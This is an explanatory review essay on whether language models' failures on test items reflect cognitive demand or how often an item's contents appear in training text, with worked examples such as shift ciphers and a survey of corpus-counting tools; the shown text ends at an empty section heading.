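# Whether the Difficulty of Test Items for Language Models Tracks Cognitive Demand or Training-Data Frequency

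## Two explanations for why a language model gets a question wrong

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a vast quantity of text how to continue any text it is given. Researchers test these models on individual questions or problems, called items. The results often look strange compared with people's, because a model may solve college-level mathematics and then make mistakes in basic arithmetic. An item's difficulty is how likely a given model, or a stated group of models or people, is to fail it. The two main explanations for that difficulty are how common the item's contents are in the text the model learned from and how much reasoning, knowledge or attention the item requires.

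In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with two encoded versions of the same sentence, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." One version shifted every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, and the other shifted every letter 12 places. When asked to decode them, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got the 13-place version exactly right but gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for the 12-place version.

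This kind of scrambling is called a shift cipher. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) gives the example of FDW with a shift of 3. To decode it, you move each letter back three places in the alphabet, so F becomes C, D becomes A and W becomes T, which spells CAT. Letters near the start of the alphabet wrap round to the end, so B becomes Y. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all.

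Cognitive demand does not easily explain why a shift of 12 is harder for the model than a shift of 13. The instructions named the shift in both cases, and a shift of 12 takes one fewer step per letter. Frequency may explain the difference, since a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text, largely because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's later model o1 did about equally well on both shifts when the hidden sentence was ordinary English, but again did worse on the shift of 12 when the sentence was improbable.

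### How a language model learns

Most of the training consists of predicting the next word. The model takes in the start of a passage and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024 journal version) gives the example "I wrote a", after which "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make that word more probable next time. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a tokenizer splits text into. The text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus, and developers scrape most of it from the Internet.

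Learning to predict the next word also gives a model practice at other tasks. Continuing "17 + 34 =" correctly requires addition, and continuing a passage that begins "In summary" requires summarizing. How much practice the model gets at each task depends on how often examples of it appear in the training text.

Developers then train the model further, for instance on following instructions. Reasoning models such as o1 also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They learn to write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before the answer. On the cipher, a chain of thought might decode one letter per line, which turns one hard guess into several easier ones. Older models can also do this if the prompt asks for it. Counts over the pretraining corpus don't include what a model practised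 during reinforcement learning, which limits what they can explain about recent models.

### The frequency account

The frequency account holds that a model's success on an item depends on how common the item's contents, answer or task are in the model's training text. McCoy and colleagues reason from what the model was trained to do, which is to predict Internet text. Such a model should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. Probable inputs should also help, though less.

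The claim about answers is the surprising one, because a cipher has exactly one right answer and its probability as English ought not to matter. The argument runs through Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor is how well a candidate answer fits the scrambled line, and the right-hand factor is how probable the candidate is as text, whatever the question. A perfect decoder gives every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so the right-hand factor makes no difference. A trained network only approximates the fit, and gives wrong sentences a value slightly above zero. Suppose the right sentence has a fit of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong one is ten times more probable as English. The wrong sentence then has the higher product, by a ratio of 1 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues claim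 only that a model should behave as though it did this multiplication, not that it actually does.

GPT-4's apocalypse sentence looks like that sort of error. It is fluent English, and its first four words have the right lengths. With few examples of shift 12 to learn from, the model would have estimated poorly how well an answer fit the input and would have relied on what sounds likely.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, make a related argument about arithmetic. They tested GPT-J-6B, whose training corpus is public, on multiplication by 23 and by 24. Its accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two, in line with how often each number appears in the corpus. Someone who has learned to multiply should do about equally well with both. In the strongest form of this explanation, a model's apparent skill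 at a task comes mostly from training on a lot of similar text, and it declines where such text is scarcer.

### The demand account

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compare what a test item requires with what a model can do. An item's cognitive demand is how much it requires of each of several abilities, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and attention. On the demand account, a model fails an item when the item requires more of some ability than the model has.

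In their illustration, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities is given an item with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because the item needs 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. Its surplus in the third ability does not make up for this. "Ability" here means the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, so raising the model's second ability to 4 or lowering the item's demand for it to 2 would make the chances of success about even.

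Calling an item demanding because models fail it doesn't explain why they fail. Psychometrics ordinarily estimates difficulty from test-takers' responses, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out. ADeLe, the test battery that Zhou and colleagues built, instead takes its demand levels from rubrics, which are written descriptions of what each level involves. A rater can apply these to an item that no model has attempted, so the ratings could turn out to be wrong about which models fail which items. An explanation has to be testable in this way.

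Training text matters on the demand account too, since a model's abilities come from its training. The two accounts differ on how that text affects an item's difficulty. In the strongest form of the demand account, training text builds general abilities, and two items with equal demands are equally hard for a model regardless of how often their particular words or numbers occur in its corpus. In the strongest form of the frequency account, how often those words or numbers occur explains most of an item's difficulty.

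### Where the two sides agree

None of these researchers attribute difficulty to training-data frequency alone. McCoy and colleagues do not expect a model's training goals to explain all its properties, and they claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, though it may manage both. Prabhakar and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Embers of Autoregression*, found that accuracy on ciphers depended on the probability of the answer, the frequency of the task and the number of steps, which is clearly a cognitive demand. Razeghi and colleagues explicitly say that they are not making a causal claim.

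Zhou and colleagues rate every item for atypicality, or how unusual it is, because a model may succeed simply by memorizing something. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that three ratings unrelated to reasoning or knowledge (how unusual an item is, how long it is, and how hard it is to guess) predict a large proportion of models' successes by themselves.

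It is hard to tell how much each factor contributes because simpler items also tend to be more common. A shift of 1 is the simplest cipher and also one of the most common, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, since it is the natural first example in a tutorial. Simplicity therefore confounds tests of frequency, because it varies with frequency and could raise accuracy on its own. Researchers have studied a shift of 13 because it is one of the few cases where the common version is not the easy one.

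### What exactly is frequent?

"Frequency" can refer to quite different quantities, and an item may be common by one of them and rare by another.

- A word or number. Razeghi and colleagues count how many times "23" occurs in the corpus. This is corpus frequency at its plainest.
- A pair of terms. They also count how often "23" and "18" occur within five words of each other, which is a co-occurrence count.
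- A fact. People word the same fact in many ways, so nobody can search for it directly. A co-occurrence count of the question's terms with the answer has to stand in: "23" near "414" for a multiplication, or a public figure's name near a date of birth.
- The whole answer string. Most long sentences occur nowhere in a corpus, and a count of zero cannot tell a likely sentence from gibberish. Researchers instead use a second language model to estimate output probability, how probable the answer is as text when one ignores the question. Prabhakar and colleagues used the older model GPT-2 for this; "mariner" came out as probable and "xcbrouw" as improbable.
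- The kind of task. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples are everywhere. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is the same sort of arithmetic, and hardly anyone has a reason to write it down. The difference is one of task frequency.
- A solution procedure. "Move each letter back by the stated number of places" is a single procedure that covers all 25 ciphers.

The GPT-4 pair holds most of these measures fixed. The answer string is identical, so its words and output probability are too. The frequency of the task differs, and with it the frequency of the scrambled strings. The last measure on the list, the number of examples of the procedure, is the same for both because shifts 12 and 13 count as the same procedure.

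The two accounts are also harder to tell apart for procedures. A model that has seen thousands of worked ciphers with other shifts might learn the general method and so decode shift 12 without trouble. One could explain its success by the frequency of the procedure or by an ability the model has acquired, and the dispute is then partly about words. The accounts differ more clearly on single numbers and answer strings, whose frequency should make no difference under the demand account.

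### Frequency and contamination

Contamination is narrower than a frequency effect. It means that the test item, or a near copy, was in the training text. A contaminated score is too high because the model may be repeating an answer from that text. A frequency effect can occur without such a copy. For example, a model can multiply by 24 more accurately than by 23 because 24 is more common in the training text, even if none of the test's multiplications appear there.

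Razeghi and colleagues use GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to illustrate the difference between contamination and looser kinds of familiarity. Its developers had measured how its scores changed when they removed test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They had also noted that the exact phrasing of their arithmetic questions was rare in that data, and concluded that memorization probably did not explain the model's arithmetic. Searching for matching text is a reasonable way to find copies, but it cannot detect an effect of how often single numbers appear in the training data. No filter could remove that effect either, since a multiplication test has to contain numbers. The atypicality rating covers both contamination and looser familiarity, so it does not distinguish between them.

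### What depends on the answer

The two explanations give different reasons to doubt that a test score alone supports a claim about ability. Razeghi and colleagues would not accept that a model reasons unless its accuracy were shown to hold up on rarer terms, and they doubt that even this would be enough. Zhou and colleagues distrust headline scores because they also depend on how demanding the test is. They describe a small DeepSeek model that scores near the ceiling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but 61.8% on the easy half of an olympiad-level set and 13.3% on the hard half. One could cite these results to show either that the model can reason or that it cannot. Zhou and colleagues interpret them to mean that the tests differ in demand and that the model's ability lies between those levels.

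Grade-school problems are presumably also far more common online than olympiad problems, so the drop from GSM8K fits either explanation. The drop between the two olympiad halves is better evidence for cognitive demand, because the reasoning ratings rise clearly between them while atypicality rises only slightly. However, atypicality is a rating of how unusual an item seems, not a count of how often similar items appear in the corpus.

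Which explanation is right also affects how to predict a model's success on new items. DeepSeek's larger model R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but as Zhou and colleagues observe, this score is a poor guide to whether it will solve any one problem from that competition, let alone a problem from elsewhere. A better prediction requires knowing which features of an item matter. If cognitive demand matters, a rater can read the item and compare its demands with the model's profile. If training-data frequency matters, the prediction requires access to the training text or a fair substitute for it. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about a simple rule that almost nobody has written about, such as a company's private code for its part numbers. The rule's low demand suggests that the job is safe to hand to a model, while its rarity makes it the kind of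 case that McCoy and colleagues warn practitioners about.

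## What each explanation predicts, and where the predictions part

### Why a probable answer should be easier

The frequency account's prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues apply to a model's choice of answer. In full, the rule is

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so it cancels when you compare two candidates. Their relative probability is the ratio of their likelihoods (how well each fits the input) multiplied by the ratio of their priors (how probable each is as text).

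The prior matters even in decoding a cipher because a trained network gives wrong answers a likelihood slightly above zero, so a large enough difference in priors can outweigh a large difference in likelihood. Suppose the right answer is an odd sentence with a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of one in a trillion, while a wrong but more ordinary sentence has a likelihood of 0.01 and a prior of one in a billion. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 9 × 10⁻¹³ for the right answer and 10⁻¹¹ for the wrong one, so the wrong answer is about 11 times as probable. With equal priors, the right answer would be 90 times as probable.

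More practice at a task should make the model better at ruling out wrong answers. If practice lowered the wrong sentence's likelihood from 0.01 to 0.0001, the model would favor the right answer by 9 to 1 despite its low prior probability. An improbable correct answer should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare tasks.

An improbable input should matter less than an improbable output, since P(input) cancels. It can lower accuracy only indirectly, if the model has learned too little about that string. McCoy and colleagues give the example of "time" and "emit", which have the same letters. The enciphered form of "time" has probably appeared more often in training, so a model may decode it more reliably. Models have also had less training on improbable outputs, and the low prior of these outputs makes errors more likely whenever the model is uncertain.

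### Ability minus demand

The demand account predicts a curve. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

A model with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with a demand of 3, a 73% chance at a demand of 2, and a 27% chance at a demand of 4. Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve like this to each model for each ability, using only items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The formula has no term for how common an item's words or numbers are.

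Psychologists have a method for building an item's difficulty out of what the item requires. It is the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, give the equation as

βᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ ηⱼ + c

Here βᵢ is the difficulty of item i, ηⱼ is the difficulty of mental operation j, and c is a constant that fixes the scale. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* defines the weight qᵢⱼ as the number of times that solving item i involves operation j. Researchers choose the weights before fitting the model, so the table of weights is their theory of what makes the items hard.

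*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* applied this to puzzles in which people continue a series of numbers. Estimated easiness started at 4.77. It fell by 1.53 if people had to notice parallel sequences, and by 3.76 if the puzzle had a progressive coefficient pattern, in which the size of the step keeps changing. At these values, a person of average ability would solve a puzzle with only the parallel sequences 96% of the time, and one with both features 37% of the time. When the researchers added an error term, the variation between items that the operations didn't explain had a standard deviation of about one unit.

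Frequency could account for some of such a remainder. As Baghaei and Hohensinn point out, the weights can also cover features unrelated to the ability being tested, such as text length. So a researcher could add a column for corpus frequency and estimate its effect alongside the others. The strongest form of the demand account predicts that this effect would be zero, while the strongest form of the frequency account predicts that it would be large and that the operations would explain little.

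### Where the predictions differ

| Comparison | Frequency account | Demand account |
|---|---|---|
| Two items with equal demands, one with commoner words, numbers or answer | Higher accuracy on the commoner item | Equal accuracy |
| Two equally common items, one more demanding | About equal accuracy | Lower accuracy on the more demanding item, along the logistic curve |
| Adding text with particular numbers or facts to the corpus | Gains on items with those numbers or facts, and little elsewhere | Gains only if the text builds an ability, and then on all items that need it |
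| Models trained on different corpora | Different items are hard for each model, depending on its corpus | The same items are hard for models with equal abilities |
| Letting the model write a chain of thought | Most help where the steps are familiar text; probable answers keep an advantage | Most help where there are many steps; no advantage for probable answers |

The two accounts make different predictions about chain of thought. Suppose a model decodes a four-letter word one letter at a time and correctly writes S, T, A, Z. The demand account predicts that joining the letters should be no harder for STAZ than for a real word, because the hard part is over. On the frequency account, the prior still applies to the final answer, so the model might "correct" its own chain and answer STAY, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe. The same tendency would help if the right answer were STAY and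 the model had decoded the last letter incorrectly.

Models with different training data can also be compared by which items they fail. Two models might both score 70% on a test but fail different items. The demand account can allow for this if their abilities differ, for instance if one knows more and the other reasons better. The failures are harder for it to explain if they follow the numbers or names that each corpus lacks. A standard assumption of item response theory is that items keep the same order of difficulty across models.

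### Why ordinary benchmarks do not separate them

In most benchmarks, the items that are common in training data are often also the simple ones. The product 3 × 4 is in every times table and takes one remembered fact. The product 347 × 862 takes nine single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding, and hardly anyone has written it down. If a model gets only the small product right, that result fits both the cognitive-demand and the frequency explanations, so it doesn't favor either one.

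The two explanations are harder to tell apart on factual questions. The treatment for a rare disease appears in few documents, and most of those assume medical training. It is also hard to say what makes one isolated fact more demanding than another, except that fewer people know it, which is close to saying that fewer people write about it. Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality correlated highly with the other demands in the ADeLe battery.

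One could try to separate the two explanations by putting both kinds of predictor into one regression. Paquin and Jain (2026) did this in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, which examines MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated the difficulty of its 14,042 items from the answers of 1,000 models with downloadable weights. They tried to predict that difficulty from nine features of the question's text, including the rarity of its words and the depth of reasoning it seemed to require.

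The nine features together explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Items that required deeper reasoning were slightly harder, by about the same amount in the sciences as in other subjects. Items with rarer words were slightly harder in the sciences but not in other subjects, though that contrast did not hold up once Paquin and Jain accounted for the grouping of items by subject.

I don't think this refutes either account, because both measures are crude. The measure of word rarity was based on general English usage, not any model's corpus, and a single word's rarity is a poor guide to whether a fact is common. The measure of reasoning relied on a parser and a list of weighted words, and it missed some mathematical symbols. Even a neural text encoder given the whole item, including the options, explained only about 13%.

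### Crossing frequency with demand

A better approach is to choose or write items so that frequency and demand vary independently. This crossed design needs at least four kinds of item: common and easy, common and hard, rare and easy, and rare and hard. The demand effect is the difference between easy and hard items of equal frequency, and the frequency effect is the difference between common and rare items of equal demand.

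Shift ciphers supply nearly all four combinations of difficulty and frequency. A shift can be undone in either direction, so a shift of 25 takes one step forward and a shift of 13 takes the most steps. Shifts of 1 and 2 both take few steps, but 1 is common and 2 is rare. Shifts of 12 and 13 both take many steps, but only 13 is common. Accuracy should be lowest at 13 if only the number of steps matters, and highest there if only frequency matters. Prabhakar and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the number of steps rose, but spiked at 13.

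A crossed design can also reveal an interaction, in which the effect of frequency depends on the level of demand. A model might work through easy items properly, even when they are oddly worded, and rely on familiarity only when items are too hard. Neither account, in its strongest form, predicts this.

However, researchers can easily see an interaction where there is none. If rare wording always adds one unit to an item's difficulty, it lowers the accuracy of the model with an ability of 3 from 95% to 88% on an item with a demand of 0, and from 50% to 27% on an item with a demand of 3. The gap grows from 7 points to 23, even though rarity adds the same one unit to both items, because the logistic curve is flat near the top and steep in the middle. Researchers therefore need to compare the gaps in log-odds, where difficulty is subtracted from ability, as well as in percentage points.

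Multiple-choice questions cause a related problem. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing, so a weak model's accuracy cannot fall far as items get harder. Paquin and Jain found that stronger models seemed to lose more as science items required deeper reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope for reasoning depth. But when they simulated answers without this interaction, the guessing floor alone produced a correlation of −0.90. A small interaction remained after they included the floor in their statistical model.

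Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, came close to a crossed experiment on grammar. They used sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with clauses nested up to six levels deep. Half the sentences were plausible, and in the other half they swapped the verbs, so that a doctor might patrol and a lawyer diagnose. Three models without extended reasoning (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored about 80% at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference at one or two levels, but at six the average gap between plausible and implausible sentences was over 9 points.

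The shape of the curve explains only part of that. A fixed penalty large enough to produce a 9-point gap at level six would produce a gap of roughly 6 points where accuracy is 80%, but the models showed hardly any gap there. So this looks like a real interaction, with models relying more on plausibility as the grammar gets harder.

Plausibility even lowered accuracy on questions about the result of an action, but it is only a stand-in for frequency, as nobody counted these combinations in a corpus. Deeply nested sentences are also rare in ordinary text, so the experiment varied the frequency of the sentence structure along with its cognitive demand. Crossed designs generally have this problem, because holding one kind of frequency fixed can leave another free to vary.

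*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, keeping the construction fixed while replacing common words with rarer ones. For one passive construction, average accuracy across seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest, but for causative verbs it was about 74% in both cases. Applying the same penalty for rare words to every construction can't explain this difference, even after allowing for the curve.

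### Mixed accounts

These results suggest a mixed account, in which frequency determines which abilities a model acquires and demand determines which items exceed those abilities. One source for this account is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which it learns in order of how often they are useful for predicting the training text. A larger model learns more of these chunks, but any model would fail an item that requires a skill it has not yet learned, even if the item's own words are common.

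Other researchers doubt that usefulness alone determines the order in which models learn skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent, when some may depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This order fits an explanation based on prerequisites, but it could also fit one based on frequency, because examples of the combined task usually contain the components.

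Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, bring complexity into the theory directly. In their simplified setting a task consists of features, and the value of learning a feature is

utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to the task

A network with room for N features should keep the N with the highest utility, which is a feature's contribution to a task multiplied by the task's share of the training data. Suppose a common task makes up 80% of the data and a rare one 20%, and each has three features that contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The common task's utilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.16, and the rare task's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04. A network with room for two features learns only about the common task. With room for three, it also learns the rare task's main feature, but it needs room for all six to learn the rare task fully. A more complex task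 also requires a larger network, because its value is spread over more features.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on mixtures of 32 such tasks, and the results matched the predicted order. Training for up to ten times longer did not help the narrow networks. They learned a little from each example of a rare task, then lost it while training on common tasks. Wider networks kept more of it between examples. Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. If this holds more widely, rarity should matter less as models grow.

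Frequency may also matter later, when a model has the relevant knowledge but uses it badly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account in which each cue in a prompt suggests a task, and the task leads to an answer. In the paper's example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the person needs to bring the car.

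In their model, each route from cue to task has a prior equal to the frequency of the cue times the frequency of the task given that cue. Their theorem compares the shortcut answer with the right one:

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (prior of shortcut route / prior of right route) × (confidence of shortcut route / confidence of right route)

This has the same form as the comparison from Bayes' rule, except that the priors apply to routes rather than answers. The theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two cues. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because it leaves little besides frequency to determine the outcome. Hu and colleagues expect it to hold when the two cues seldom occur together in training text. They also give a looser version, in which the prompt can shift the balance by a limited amount but a large enough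 difference in frequency outweighs that shift.

Researchers tested the account by asking models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description with one fact that ruled out one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, was wrong on 23.9% of the 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. But comparing two people against a description is also more demanding than recalling one fact. The errors nearly disappeared when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, which the demand account could also explain.

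### Could a mixed account be refuted?

A mixed account can easily become too flexible to test if every failed measure of frequency can be replaced by a more specific one that nobody has counted. Hu and colleagues checked whether models simply picked the more famous scientist, measuring fame by the views, length and links of Wikipedia pages. In all eight model settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They concluded that the shortcut comes from specific associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than fame in general. That may be right, but they had no access to the training text and did not count those associations.

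The same goes for demand, since a researcher who can choose any list of mental operations will usually find one that fits. Baghaei and Hohensinn showed how easily this happens by generating 1,000 random tables of weights at each of several densities for two English tests. Difficulties reconstructed from these tables had an average correlation of 0.50 to 0.55 with the real ones. The published theory of the listening test had a correlation of 0.85, which put it in the top 5% of the random results. The theory of the reading test had a correlation of 0.72, just short of the top 5%.

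A testable mixed account has to specify how it measures frequency and demand, and how they combine, before anyone looks at the failures. The rule in Huang and colleagues comes close to this. It would be wrong if a small network consistently learned a low-utility feature instead of a high-utility one, or if making a task more common did not reduce the network size needed to learn it.

There is already evidence against the view that training data alone determines what a model gets wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) studied small models on SCAN, a test of following made-up commands. How often concepts appeared in training, alone or together, was only weakly related to whether a model got an item right. Each model's internal representation of the concepts was a better predictor, and it depended partly on the model's random starting point, even when the training data was identical. A mixed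 account can allow for this variation by predicting average difficulty over many training runs, which is practical to check for small models but rarely for large ones.

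## Counting how often a test item's contents occur in training text

To test the frequency account, researchers have to measure how common an item is in training text. For the question "What is 24 times 18?", whose answer is 432, they have to decide what to count, how to search for it, what to divide the count by and what scale to use. Each decision can change which items look rare.

### From an item to a number

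Razeghi and colleagues used questions of exactly this form. There are at least four things one could count for it:

- The number 24 by itself. This gives a huge count, since even the rarer numbers in their study occurred millions of times. But most of those 24s are hours, dates and page numbers.
- The pair 24 and 18. Razeghi and colleagues accepted either order within their five-word window, so "aged 18 to 24" would count, although it has nothing to do with multiplication.
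- The number and the answer, 24 and 432. This is closer to the fact being tested, but some of these pairs are coincidences too.
- The whole expression, "24 times 18". Nearly every match is relevant, but there are few of them, and people also write 24 × 18, 24\*18 and 18 times 24.

Counting a more specific unit gives more relevant matches, but a low count is weaker evidence that the content is rare in the training text. A count of zero for "24 times 18" might mean that the training text lacks the product or that it contains the product written another way. A count for 24 alone describes a group of items. Razeghi and colleagues compared that count with the model's average accuracy on 24 times each number from 1 to 50.

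The search can then count either occurrences or documents. A web page that lists multiples of 24 might contain "24" fifty times, but a document count would record it once.

To compare counts from different corpora, you have to divide each count by the size of its corpus, which depends on how you split the text into tokens. The Pile, a public corpus, has about 286 billion tokens by one published method and 380 billion by another.

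A pair of common terms will also share many documents by chance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, corrected for this when they counted facts such as the location of a company's headquarters. They found the share of documents that contain the subject, P(s), the object, P(o), and both, P(s, o), and calculated

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂ [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

The same formula works for 24 and 432. Suppose that a corpus has 200 million documents, of which 20 million contain 24 and 800,000 contain 432. If the two numbers were unrelated, about 80,000 documents would contain both. If 160,000 actually do, half of that number would be expected by chance. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 2 and its logarithm is 1, so I is 0.0008.

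The last step is to take the logarithm of the count. Word counts range from a handful to billions, and on an ordinary scale a few very common words would dominate any comparison. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 occurrences to 1,000 is as big a step as going from 1 million to 10 million. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to add a small number to every count or drop the zeros. Jiang and colleagues dropped the few facts whose value of I was zero or below. The two terms in those facts appeared together no more often than expected by chance, so these are among the facts a model had the least opportunity to learn.

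### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through a whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the paper's toy example, the string "aabaca", the sorted texts are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Those that start with "a" fill the first four places, so "a" occurs four times.

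Counting a phrase in a real corpus works the same way. The program finds the first and last entries of the phrase's block by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings. Infini-gram counts a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

The index takes up a lot of disk space, at 7 bytes per token. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by compressing the text and storing only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, computing the others when needed. Its index covers 46 terabytes of text and is 44% of the size of the corpus, but a query can take seconds.

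It also searches raw characters instead of tokens, so a search for "24" would match 1924 and 3,240. Adding a space on each side of the search string would remove those matches, but the search would then miss every 24 before a comma or question mark.

Suffix arrays work well for counting phrases. For terms that are some distance apart, one can use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To count documents with both 24 and 432, the program finds the documents that appear in both numbers' lists. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) combined such an index with a tool that splits a corpus among many processors and adds up their counts, and applied both to ten corpora.

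OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's response rather than a test item. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In one case, a model correctly solved a competition problem by working out that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and that line of working appeared verbatim in its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the response. The tool also doesn't give a full count of matches, because of the ten-document limit.

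### Facts and paraphrases

Names are harder to count than numbers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "Apple", which appears in many contexts unrelated to the company, whereas "NVIDIA" almost always refers to the company. Their formula gives common words less weight, but it doesn't separate documents about the company from the rest.

Entity linking software uses the surrounding text to match each mention of a name to an entry in a reference list, such as a Wikipedia article. "Cupertino" and "Cupertino, California" then count as the same place, and "apple pie" doesn't count as a mention of the company Apple. The frequency of a fact is the number of documents that mention both its subject and its answer. This count only approximates how often the fact is stated, because a document can mention Apple and Cupertino without saying that Apple's headquarters is there. The linking software also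 makes mistakes.

Exact matching can miss most of what a researcher wants to count. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, searched an English web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens for "olympics gold medalist" and found 838 exact matches. Dropping the "s" from "olympics" raised the count to 95,816. Their program finds such variants by comparing each word in the query with words of similar meaning and allowing for extra or missing words. It cannot match "U.S." to "United States" because it compares single words.

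This kind of search also found a maths test item that appeared in the corpus with different numbers. The test asked for the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the corpus had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The search is useful for finding out how often a model has seen a type of problem, but not for comparing 24 with 23, because treating similar numbers as interchangeable removes the difference that Razeghi and colleagues were measuring.

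To find looser paraphrases, researchers can search by meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Yoneda and colleagues say this captures coarse similarity of topic. The search also ranks passages instead of counting them, so researchers have to decide how close a passage must be to count as a match. A search for "What is 24 times 18?" would probably return many lessons on multiplication, which would reflect task frequency more than the frequency of this item.

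### Which corpora are open

A count is reliable only to the extent that the corpus matches the model's training text. The developers of a few model families have published that text.

| Corpus | Approximate size in tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 380 billion | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| C4 | 200 billion | T5 |
| Dolma | 3 trillion | The first OLMo models |
| OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training mixes | 4.6 trillion | OLMo 2 (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) |
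| Dolma 3 Mix | 6 trillion | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) |
| Olmicro's pretraining data | 0.4 to 5 trillion, depending on the model | Olmicro (five sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters) |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first version's training corpus, and *OLMo* (2024) adds tools that show which text a model was trained on at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) document the later versions. Other fully open models include Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus.

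Until recently, researchers could do this kind of counting only for weak models. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's November 2026 announcement of a new set of small models. Researchers can now also do it for Olmo 3.1 Think, a much more capable reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME.

Researchers still can't count how often a test item's contents occur in the training text of most models people use. OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's training data, and many models with downloadable weights are released without their training text. Sometimes researchers can use a recreation of the data instead. For example, RedPajama is an open attempt to recreate the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, but counts from it are only estimates of the counts in the original data.

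### Estimating frequency when the corpus is secret

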